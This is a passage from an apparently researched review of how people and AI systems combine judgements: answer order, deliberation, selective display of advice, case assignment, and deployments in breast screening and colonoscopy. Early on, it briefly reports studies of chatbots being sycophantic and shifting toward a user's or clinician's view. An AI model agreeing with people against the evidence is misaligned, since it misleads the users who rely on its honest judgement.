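People may be more willing to change their answers when they can ask the AI for its reasons. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered 72 questions alone and then discussed each with GPT-3.5, an old model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so answering first did little to stop them from improving. But the model alone scored 75%, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

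Keeping the answers separate also means the model can't use what the person knows. Expert input raised the share of runs that listed the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, although part of the gain came from the model copying the answer from the expert's list. A doctor can share what she has observed without her conclusion, for instance that there is a thin line near the top of the left lung, but her choice of what to mention will still reveal some of what she suspects. The procedure also takes longer, since she has to write out her own answer and describe the case neutrally.

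Comparing the two sets of conclusions brings back some of the risk. The clinical study warns that a model may drift towards the clinician's view whenever someone combines them. Its experiments gave the model the clinician's reasoning together with the case, so they did not test a model that had already answered separately. Huang and Zhang's models had already answered, however, and most still shifted. It seems safer for the person to compare the answers than to ask the chatbot which is better.

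The evidence for separate answers is therefore mostly indirect. A direct test would compare the arrangement used in the GPT-4 trial to one in which the same model answers before it sees the doctor's view.

Changing the instructions takes less effort than running a second conversation. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that telling six models not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy only moderately and could backfire. Sycophancy fell almost to zero when the models considered what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and they still responded to real evidence.

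### Discussing the points of disagreement

Having a person and an AI answer separately doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) tested a method in which the two discuss the parts of the decision on which they differ. The 153 participants predicted whether a university had admitted each of four applicants. One group worked alone, while another answered first, then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation and could revise their answer. The deliberation group first said how much each attribute, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. They then saw the AI's figures for the same attributes and could discuss any of them with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5.

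The AI could revise its figures too, by a fixed rule:

new AI figure = ((1 − *U*) × AI's figure + *S* × person's figure) / ((1 − *U*) + *S*)

*U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, and the person thinks they subtract 5. If *U* is 0.4, an argument of strength 0.6 moves the AI's estimate to +4, while one of strength 0.2 moves it only to +8.5. The AI's movement therefore depends on the quality of the argument, not just on the person's disagreement. However, the rule can move the AI only towards the person, even when the argument is poor, and it relies on a language model to judge the argument's strength.

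| | Human-first | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 60% |
| Overreliance | 65% | 47% |
| Underreliance | 29% | 32% |
| Median weight of advice | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Median time per applicant | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Deliberation was significantly more accurate than the human-first order and reduced overreliance without significantly changing underreliance. It was not significantly more accurate than working alone, which took 23 seconds. Some of the discussions also revealed that the AI favoured American applicants over Asian ones, and 15 of the 48 people in the deliberation group identified biases in its views.

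The AI's low accuracy favored any design that encourages doubt. The researchers had picked difficult applicants, so the AI was right only about half the time, no better than chance. If people followed right and wrong advice at the rates in the table but the AI were right 90% of the time, deliberation would score 66.5% and human-first 67.4%. The two would score the same if the AI were right about 86% of the time. In practice, people would probably trust a better AI more, so these figures only show how much the result depends on the AI's accuracy.

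The gain may come from judging each attribute first rather than from the conversation. The deliberation group had to do this before seeing anything from the AI, while the human-first group gave only an overall prediction. A human-first group that also judged each attribute might have done just as well in far less than four minutes.

### Building an analysis step by step

*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, found that joint work did not clearly beat the AI-first order. The researchers gave 800 people 15 minutes to prepare to negotiate food aid with the commander of a refugee camp. The case file had 15 documents, some of them contradictory, totalling nearly 7,000 words. Participants then answered questions about each side's aims and limits, where the two sides agreed, and what deal might work.

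One group had only the documents and a notepad. A second also had an ordinary chatbot. In the AI-first design, a third group started with a finished AI analysis, laid out in a framework that professional negotiators use. In the joint design, a fourth group started with the same framework, but empty. The AI filled it in as people asked questions, and they could accept or reject its later changes. The chatbots all ran on a GPT-5.6 model, much newer than the models in most of the experiments so far.

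Ma and colleagues scored how many of the points that experienced negotiators considered important appeared in people's answers. The three groups with AI covered 3.7 percentage points more than the group without it, and the two groups with the framework covered 2.4 percentage points more than the group with the ordinary chatbot. People who built the analysis step by step covered 3.2 percentage points more than those who received a finished one, but the confidence interval, from −0.1 to 6.5, includes zero. They also reported slightly less effort (6.17 versus 6.55 on a seven-point scale). People did not find the preparation easier with any form of AI than without it.

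People who built the analysis themselves, step by step, asked for more kinds of help than those who started with a finished analysis. They were much more likely to ask what the commander wanted, where the two sides' interests met and what to offer. Of those who started with the finished analysis, 37% never used the chatbot. Although the step-by-step group had directed the work, they did not feel that the result was more their own. All the AI groups felt less ownership than people who worked without AI.

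Coverage is also different from accuracy or appropriate reliance. People could look at the AI's analysis or their chat history while they answered, so a high score may partly reflect what the AI wrote. AI did not help them foresee more of the risks in the deals they proposed. They rarely questioned it, and only 72 of 2,992 messages asked the AI to check, defend, correct or support a claim. The analysis included fewer than half of the 1,712 people who entered the study, and completion rates differed between groups, which weakens all the comparisons.

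### Questions in place of a verdict

An AI can also ask questions and leave the conclusion to the person. For instance, it might ask whether one example is enough to prove a general claim, instead of explaining that it isn't. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. People recognised flawed statements better with questions than with explanations or no help. This resembles the meal experiment in which people learned more from a relevant fact without a recommendation. However, the AI was always correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether questions protect people from an AI's mistakes.

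Experts may need questions less. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) showed six spine specialists a system that predicted how well treatments for back pain would work and displayed questions next to its predictions, such as whether the patient's age was relevant. The specialists generally thought the questions would not help them reflect, because they already considered these factors or thought them unimportant. They saw some use for the questions as reminders at the end of a long day, or as a way to help novices understand the system.

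Many chatbots now ask questions for a different reason, to find out what the user wants before answering. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people making everyday choices, such as which smart lock to buy. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before getting a recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, such as installation within a week.

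People who had answered the chatbot's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about, although the chatbot had followed the preference they gave. Their general trust in the AI was no higher, so a trust survey would not have revealed the problem.

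Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* recommends putting questions alongside AI output to encourage critical thinking, and cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and recommends testing them with the system's actual users.

Some users would rather a chatbot gave them a verdict than asked them questions, even on matters with no correct answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) argues that asking a chatbot to settle subjective personal questions makes it easy to hand over the judgement. It describes alternatives, such as asking the chatbot how to approach the decision or what other perspectives there are. Chatbots' study modes offer a similar choice for schoolwork.

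## Showing no recommendation, or showing it only sometimes

Chatbots that ask questions instead of giving a verdict leave the conclusion to the person. Other kinds of AI can do the same if the designer hides their answers. The designer can show evidence instead of the answer, show the answer only when it is likely to help, or assign each case to either the person or the AI alone. The value of withholding the answer depends on how accurate the AI is, as does the value of having the person answer first.

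### Evidence in place of an answer

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but most decision support works like Bluster. Miller thinks cognitive forcing does too, because it still gives a recommendation, only after a delay.

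The alternative, evaluative AI, draws on research showing that experts use intuition to narrow the options, then look for facts that support or rule out each one. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it, which software that justifies a single diagnosis doesn't help them do.

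Suppose a doctor is examining a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software highlights three likely ones, and she chooses to explore basal cell carcinoma. The evidence it lists for that diagnosis is the lesion's location on the back, its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding. The evidence against it is the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour. She can then explore melanoma in the same way.

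Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. Recommendations may still be better for decisions made in large numbers. Miller also concedes that evaluative AI will probably take more effort and that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too.

#### Tests of evaluative AI

*From Evidence to Decision* reports the most favourable test. In it, 302 people judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's recommendation, another saw evidence without being told which price it supported, and a third saw evidence for and against all three prices. For the last two groups, overreliance and underreliance describe how often people's answers matched the recommendation they hadn't seen.

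| | Recommendation | Unlabelled evidence | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person states and the truth (0 or 1). People with evidence on every option had significantly better scores than the other groups and took no longer.

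However, the researchers had chosen the houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Showing evidence on every option instead of a recommendation reduced overreliance by about 21 points and raised underreliance by about 7. Suppose those rates stayed the same with a better AI, and everyone who stopped following a wrong answer found the right one. Showing evidence would then lead to more right answers only if the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, hiding the recommendation would lead to about five fewer right answers in 100.

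Evidence can also mislead people the way a recommendation would. In a follow-up where people explained their choices, the evidence about one house pointed strongly to a medium price. Everyone who saw evidence on every option chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) had a less encouraging result. 375 people in Germany each saw 20 facts about each of four strangers and estimated how likely each stranger was to earn more than the median income. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 strangers in the pool. Estimates were graded by Brier score, where lower is better and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. People who saw only the AI's recommendation averaged 0.173, and people without AI averaged 0.200. Those with evaluative AI, who clicked buttons to see the evidence, averaged 0.230, the worst of the five groups.

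These differences were not significant, and each person made only four judgements, so the ranking may be due to chance. Only 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence on both sides for all four strangers, which supports Miller's worry that people would ignore the evidence.

Recommendations can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they accepted a theme. The researchers measured this threshold as

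*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

where *H* is the share of real themes people accept, *F* is the share of false ones they accept, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *c* means a stricter threshold, and 0 is neutral. The baseline without AI was about 1.16. Recommendations lowered it by 0.19, or by 0.34 when they came with explanations. Evidence without a recommendation did not change it significantly, but people took 49 seconds per puzzle instead of the 29 they took with a plain recommendation.

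For someone moderately good at telling real themes from false ones, a drop in *c* from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of real themes they accept from about 25% to 37%, and the share of false themes from 5% to 9%. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, and it would worry a forensic analyst who might accuse an innocent person. But participants' threshold was very strict without recommendations, so the recommendations may have corrected for too much caution.

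None of these experiments used an AI that was right more than about 75% of the time, so they don't directly test the objection that hiding a reliable answer makes people less accurate. The argument for hiding the answer is stronger in training, because people choosing between meals learned more when they saw only an explanation.

### Advice only when it should help

A designer can also show the recommendation only in some cases. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, first reanalysed the experiment in which Green and Chen had people predict how risky it was to release defendants. In the human-first group, people's provisional answers were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of cases. When people had been more accurate than the algorithm, seeing its estimate made their answers worse 32% of the time.

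Noti and Chen therefore added a second model to determine when to show the estimate. The person first records a provisional answer. The second model receives the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the person's answer, and predicts whether the algorithm's estimate is closer to the truth. If so, the person sees the estimate and can revise. Otherwise, the provisional answer stands. The researchers trained this model on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people, labelled by whether the algorithm had been more accurate than the person.

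In the test, 1,096 online participants each judged 50 defendants. The score is 1 minus the squared error, so a prediction of 30% for a defendant who caused no trouble scores 0.91. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| When people saw the estimate | Score | Adopted it exactly when it differed from theirs | Harmless defendants rated high-risk | Risky defendants rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
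| Never | 0.719 | – | 53% | 36% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% | 39% | 44% |
| Always (human-first) | 0.770 | 30.5% | 38% | 42% |
| When the model predicted it would help | 0.781 | 73.5% | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it was in fact closer | 0.825 | 72.3% | 20% | 38% |

The model's choices gave significantly better scores than showing the estimate every time, though the gain was small. Showing it only when it was in fact closer would require knowing the outcome, but the result suggests that a better model could improve decisions considerably. With the model's choices, people wrongly rated fewer harmless defendants as high-risk but missed more of the risky ones, so a court that mainly wanted to avoid releasing dangerous people might prefer to show the estimate every time.

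Selective display also preserved people's useful habit of sometimes predicting a risk of zero. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who saw its estimate every time almost stopped doing so. People who never saw the estimate predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and people who saw it selectively, 11.0%. Both groups were more accurate than usual when they predicted zero.

#### Newer policies

A system can also take into account whether the person is likely to accept the advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes a method that estimates this from the confidence of the person and the AI when they disagree. It shows advice when doing so should add value, given the costs for that person and setting. In a simplified version for yes-or-no questions, showing the advice is worthwhile if

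*a*(2*q* − 1) > *k*

where *a* is the chance that the person accepts the advice, *q* is the chance that the AI is right given that they disagree, and *k* is the cost of the interruption, measured in right answers. If *q* is 0.8 and the person accepts half of such advice, showing it gains 0.3 of a right answer on average. If they accept only 5%, it gains 0.03, which may not be worth a doctor's time.

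Other policies take into account how advice given now affects later cases. *When not to help* (2025) simulates a user who loses interest when an AI gives needless advice. Withholding advice in familiar situations led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for none. No people took part, so the result depends on the assumption that needless advice makes users disengage. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a learned policy with people and limited how often it could show support. The policy helped more when people followed the advice.

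### Is scarce advice more persuasive?

People who saw the algorithm's estimate in only some cases adopted it more than twice as often as those who saw it every time. This was true even when the computer chose the cases at random, so better-chosen advice can't be the whole explanation. Within the random group, people who happened to see fewer estimates followed them more. Noti and Chen call this the *scarcity effect*. They suspect that people get used to constant advice and value rare advice more.

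The correlation between how often people saw the estimate and how often they adopted it was −0.23, so frequency explains only about 5% of the differences in adoption within that group. Noti and Chen acknowledge that other factors could have contributed to the larger gap between occasional and constant advice.

A later experiment suggests that the effect depends on who receives the advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised them either every time or selectively. Selective advice increased acceptance among people who considered themselves experts but tended to reduce it among others. The self-rated experts also found selective advice less burdensome, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views. When the AI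 advised every time, their acceptance declined over time, even though the advice was always sound.

When the AI shows no recommendation, less confident people may have to make a hard decision without help. In a hospital, for example, selective display might therefore make senior radiologists more receptive to the AI and trainees less receptive. However, the experiment measured how expert people felt, which may not match their actual expertise.

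### Radiologists who misweighted the AI

Designers who show advice selectively assume that people benefit from advice when it is good. The best evidence against relying on this assumption comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), in which 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses.

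Most participants never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. A third group of 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings let the researchers compare a radiologist's judgement of a patient with and without the AI.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they moved their answers towards its predictions, but seeing the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when they confidently ruled out a finding or when the radiologist was unsure. They reduced accuracy when the predictions were uncertain or when the radiologist had already confidently ruled out the finding.

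To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their beliefs. Leaving out its constant, it is

log(new odds) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(own odds)

where *L* is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.87 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI roughly a quarter of its proper weight. If a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20% and *L* is 8, the correct new probability is 67%. With the estimated weights, she would reach only 34%.

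Some readings got worse, seemingly because radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray. They also gave the AI too little weight, but a radiologist who made only that mistake would waste good advice and still move in the right direction.

Suppose the AI gives most patients a 15% chance of a finding, but usually gives 60% when there is a shadow like the one the radiologist has just noticed. If it gives 30% this time, she should lower her estimate, even though 30% is higher than most patients get. Actual radiologists made this kind of mistake when the AI predicted between 20% and 60%. On average, they raised their probabilities where a correct calculation would have lowered them.

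In about a quarter of readings, the model predicted that the AI would help even someone who treated the AI's prediction as independent. The average gap between the radiologist's probability and the reference diagnosis fell by 0.111 in those readings. It rose by 0.043 in the readings, about a fifth of the total, where the model predicted a move in the wrong direction, and by 0.033 in the rest. Weighted by frequency, these changes almost exactly cancel, which is why there was no improvement on average.

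### Assigning each case to a person or an AI

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to calculate who should decide each case, weighing the harm of mistakes against about $10 of a radiologist's time per patient. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If missed findings are costly enough, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Dividing cases this way could lead to fewer costly mistakes than having radiologists work alone, and save about $5 per patient.

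Radiologists have useful information to add, but the researchers favour assigning cases because radiologists combine it badly with the AI's. If they combined the two correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist working with the AI. Training might change the recommendation, as might a better AI than the academic one in this study, which dates from 2019. The scheme is also calculated from experimental data, and nobody has shown that it works in a hospital.

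Radiologists might behave differently if they knew how the hospital assigned cases. For example, if they received only the cases on which the AI was unsure, they might expect every case to be difficult. Agarwal and colleagues leave such changes in expectations out of their calculation and refer readers to a 2025 follow-up by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*.

Assigning cases also requires knowing who is better at each one. In the theory that Nalisnick and colleagues examine, a case should go to the person if they are more likely than the AI to be right, which has to be estimated from the data the system has. Two patients may have identical cloudy areas on their X-rays, but only one has a persistent cough, which makes pneumonia more likely. If the system has only the X-rays, it must assign both patients the same way, even if the history would let a radiologist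 diagnose one of them easily. The more a person relies on information the system lacks, the harder it is to assign cases well.

Companies face a similar choice about which answers people should review when AI agents draft them and a second AI checks them. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, propose having experts grade a sample of the answers that pass this check. A statistical test then sets the minimum checker score and the maximum number of attempts for an answer to go out without review. A company would need 59 graded answers with no mistakes to show with 95% confidence that one fixed rule has an error rate below 5%, and more to compare several rules.

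In a test on questions about financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts graded more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well below the 5% limit. Experts still had to handle about three-quarters of the questions. The guarantee covers only the average error rate on similar tasks, so the rate could be much higher for one type of question.

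### Combining separate answers

A hospital can collect answers from both the person and the AI and combine them with a formula, instead of choosing between them. One formula that Nalisnick and colleagues analyse multiplies the AI's probability for each diagnosis by how often, when that diagnosis is correct, the person gives the answer they gave in this case. It then scales the results to add up to 1.

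Suppose the AI puts the chance of a pneumothorax at 70% and the radiologist says there isn't one. She says this for 20% of patients who have one and 90% of patients who don't. The combined chance is then (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.14 / 0.41, or about 34%. The formula assumes that her errors and the AI's are independent, so she should answer before seeing the AI's estimate. It also treats a hesitant "no" the same as a certain one, so it ignores how sure she is.

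In arbitration, which is simpler, the AI and a reader judge each case separately, and another reader decides when they disagree. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, tested this on 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye. They reconstructed the procedure from labels that three retina specialists and the AI had given independently, rather than running it live. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the AI.

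Using the AI as one of the first two readers roughly halved the number of human readings compared with arbitration between human readers. It did not significantly change accuracy for diabetic retinopathy or blocked retinal veins. For age-related macular degeneration, which the specialists disagreed about more often, the procedure with the AI found between 84% and 95% of cases, depending on which specialists took part, compared with 85% for the specialists alone. Using the AI also produced more false alarms.

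Arbitration corrected most of the AI's false alarms but, depending on the readers, only 2 to 20 of the 67 cases of macular degeneration that the AI missed. An AI error is corrected only when both the first reader and the arbitrator get the case right. If the first reader makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody checks the photograph again, and if the arbitrator makes it, the wrong answer stands. Hiding the AI's answer stops it from misleading the readers, but can't help when a photograph is hard for both the readers and the AI to classify.

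### Consent and responsibility

A radiologist who signs a report without seeing the AI's prediction may not know there was one. If the software had flagged a tumour she missed, she could reasonably object that someone else had chosen what she saw. Miller argues for giving more control to the person accountable for a decision, but withholding advice can reduce that person's control if they can't see the advice when they want it.

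A user can agree in advance to a rule for withholding advice, provided she understands it. Wolczynski and colleagues told participants that the AI gave advice selectively, but the advice was actually withheld at random. This was useful for the experiment, but a hospital that did the same would mislead its staff about what a missing recommendation meant.

Even with an honest rule for when to show recommendations, a user of Noti and Chen's system might take the absence of one to mean that her answer was at least as good as the algorithm's. The published averages imply that this was wrong in about one in five cases where no recommendation was shown, because the hidden estimate was closer to the truth. A hospital should therefore tell staff how often a withheld recommendation would have been better than their own answer, not just that the software shows recommendations when they can help.

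Patients usually have no say in the rule for when radiologists see an AI prediction. Hiding uncertain predictions may improve diagnoses overall, but it harms patients whose illness a hidden prediction would have revealed. Showing every prediction harms other patients, whose radiologists would have been right without it. Whoever chooses the rule is therefore partly responsible for these mistakes, even though the radiologist signs the report. The same is true of a company that decides to release AI answers without review as long as no more than 5% are wrong.

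A hospital can return some control to the radiologist by letting her open the hidden prediction after she records her own answer. If she opens it every time, she is working in the human-first order. The hospital could also have another radiologist review some cases where the prediction stayed hidden, to check whether the rule is withholding advice that patients needed.

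## Records from working systems, and who is blamed for errors

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided when people saw the AI's answer, while doctors at work partly decide this for themselves. Their records cover far more patients than any experiment, but make it harder to tell what effect the order had. Hospitals also have to consider legal blame, because the order that leads jurors to blame doctors least may not be the one that produces the fewest mistakes.

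### Breast screening in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of mammograms (breast X-rays) from 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either found something suspicious, the two discussed the case with a head radiologist and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Radiologists could read each scan in ordinary software or in a viewer with AI from the company Vara, which employs some of the researchers.

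The AI viewer mixed three of the orders. It was AI-first for the least suspicious scans, which it tagged as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It was human-first for the most suspicious scans, raising an alert only if the radiologist had called the scan unsuspicious. It showed no verdict on the remaining scans, about 39%, although a radiologist could infer from the missing tag that the AI had not classed the scan as clearly normal.

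For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist read the scans in the AI viewer. The software rated 3,959 of these women's scans suspicious enough for an alert and showed 2,233 of the alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of those shown (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown.

That is a high rate of changed minds for a human-first design. The veterinary radiologists changed theirs in about 5% of disagreements. The German alerts appeared on fewer than one scan in 100, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. Accepting one also had limited consequences, since colleagues would discuss the case before anyone recalled the woman.

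Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim may be too strong, because the published counts don't show how many of those cancers the other radiologist had also flagged. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were missed cancers. Finding out will take two to three years of follow-up.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI viewer and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same number of women, 37.4 per 1,000 with the viewer and 38.3 without it. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and sometimes never becomes dangerous. Some of the extra diagnoses may therefore have led to unnecessary treatment.

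#### Radiologists who chose their viewer after seeing the tag

The researchers let radiologists choose their viewer, and learned during the study that the AI's tag was affecting that choice. Some radiologists read all the scans tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer lacked a synchronised zoom for much of the study, and because a suspicious scan was easier to discuss when everyone had marked it in the same software.

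The group without AI therefore had a larger share of suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues called the bias severe and changed their analysis plan. They gave most weight to scans that had a similar chance of being read in either viewer, given the radiologists involved and the AI's tag. In the raw figures, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI viewer and 6.0 without it, and recalled more women with it (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). After the adjustment, the relative increase in cancers found more than doubled, and recalls were lower with the AI viewer than without it. Several checks, including one with a placebo in place of the AI, showed no sign of remaining bias. The benefit is therefore plausible, but it depends on the statistical model.

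The evidence about order is much weaker still, because the comparison is between using the AI viewer and not using it, and there was no group with only the tags or only the alerts. The tags also influenced who could get an alert, since a radiologist who left the AI viewer whenever a scan had no normal tag would never see an alert on the scans most likely to trigger one. In the group without the AI viewer, the software found 3,140 scans suspicious enough for an alert, but no alert could appear even if the radiologist called the scan unsuspicious. Some radiologists in that group had also seen the tags in the worklist before switching viewers, so they were not working entirely without AI.

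The counts allow a rough estimate of the harm from the tag. It was nearly always right, since only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists found were in scans the AI considered normal. Radiologists found 20 of these among 154,891 scans with the AI viewer and 25 among 107,164 without it. At the rate without the viewer, the AI group would have found about 16 more. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, and the figures are unadjusted, so this is only weak evidence that people look less carefully at a scan the AI has cleared. Even if the loss is real, it is small compared with the 204 cancers found after radiologists accepted the AI's alerts.

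Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal, 30 seconds on scans with no opinion from the AI, and 99 seconds on scans with an alert. The researchers couldn't time readings in the other software, and normal scans are quicker to read, so these figures don't show how much time the tag saved.

A Swedish randomised trial provides stronger evidence that AI helps in screening, though it didn't compare these orders either. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it), so the lighter workload does not seem to have caused more cancers to be missed.

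### Feedback on finished reports and reviews

Virtual Radiologic, an American company whose radiologists read scans for hospitals, goes further than the German alerts by running its AI only after a radiologist has signed the report. Its chief medical officer, Ben Strong, says in Carey's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that this order is meant to avoid biasing the radiologist. Software compares the report with the AI's output for five dangerous conditions, such as bleeding in the skull. If they differ, a second radiologist arbitrates and returns the case to the first, who decides whether to amend the report. The article gives no figures on how often this happens or how often the AI is right.

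A randomised experiment in peer review tested AI feedback on finished work. Reviewers for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, first wrote their assessments of papers. A system built from several language models then commented on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27% of reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews. The updated reviews grew by 80 words on average, and researchers judged them more informative than the originals without knowing which was which. Reviewers assigned to receive feedback also had longer discussions with the papers' authors afterwards.

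The feedback pointed out vague comments, possible misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. It did not recommend accepting or rejecting a paper, so reviewers could act on it without changing their verdict, which may be easier than changing a diagnosis. Longer and clearer reviews are useful to authors but don't show that the conference chose better papers. The trial shows that people will revise finished work when feedback is optional, but it had no group that received AI help before writing, so it doesn't show that this order is better.

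### Colonoscopy after months of AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist searches live video of the bowel for growths while AI software marks suspicious spots. This is the AI-first order, and an endoscopist who always works this way gets little practice at searching alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and others that looked for a loss of skill. Four centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some examination dates but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 unaided ones from the three months after.

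The share of colonoscopies in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients. However, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

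A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes made at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may just have changed their habits. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI, and that the study did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel.

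van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept that something changed but call it skill reallocation, in which doctors practise a task less and turn their attention to others. They recommend regular periods with the AI switched off and separate checks of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied to this and other letters that they had meant to generate hypotheses, and that clinical trials should now test whether the effect is real.

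A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 endoscopists work without AI, then with it, then without it again, for 5,013 colonoscopies in total. They counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
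|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement with AI was significant. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the change in odds from before to after runs from a fall of 24% to a rise of 12%. In Poland, the adjusted odds fell by 31%, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss of that size. But the studies used different measures, and the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. The Norwegian endoscopists also had months of extra practice by the last phase, which could hide a small loss.

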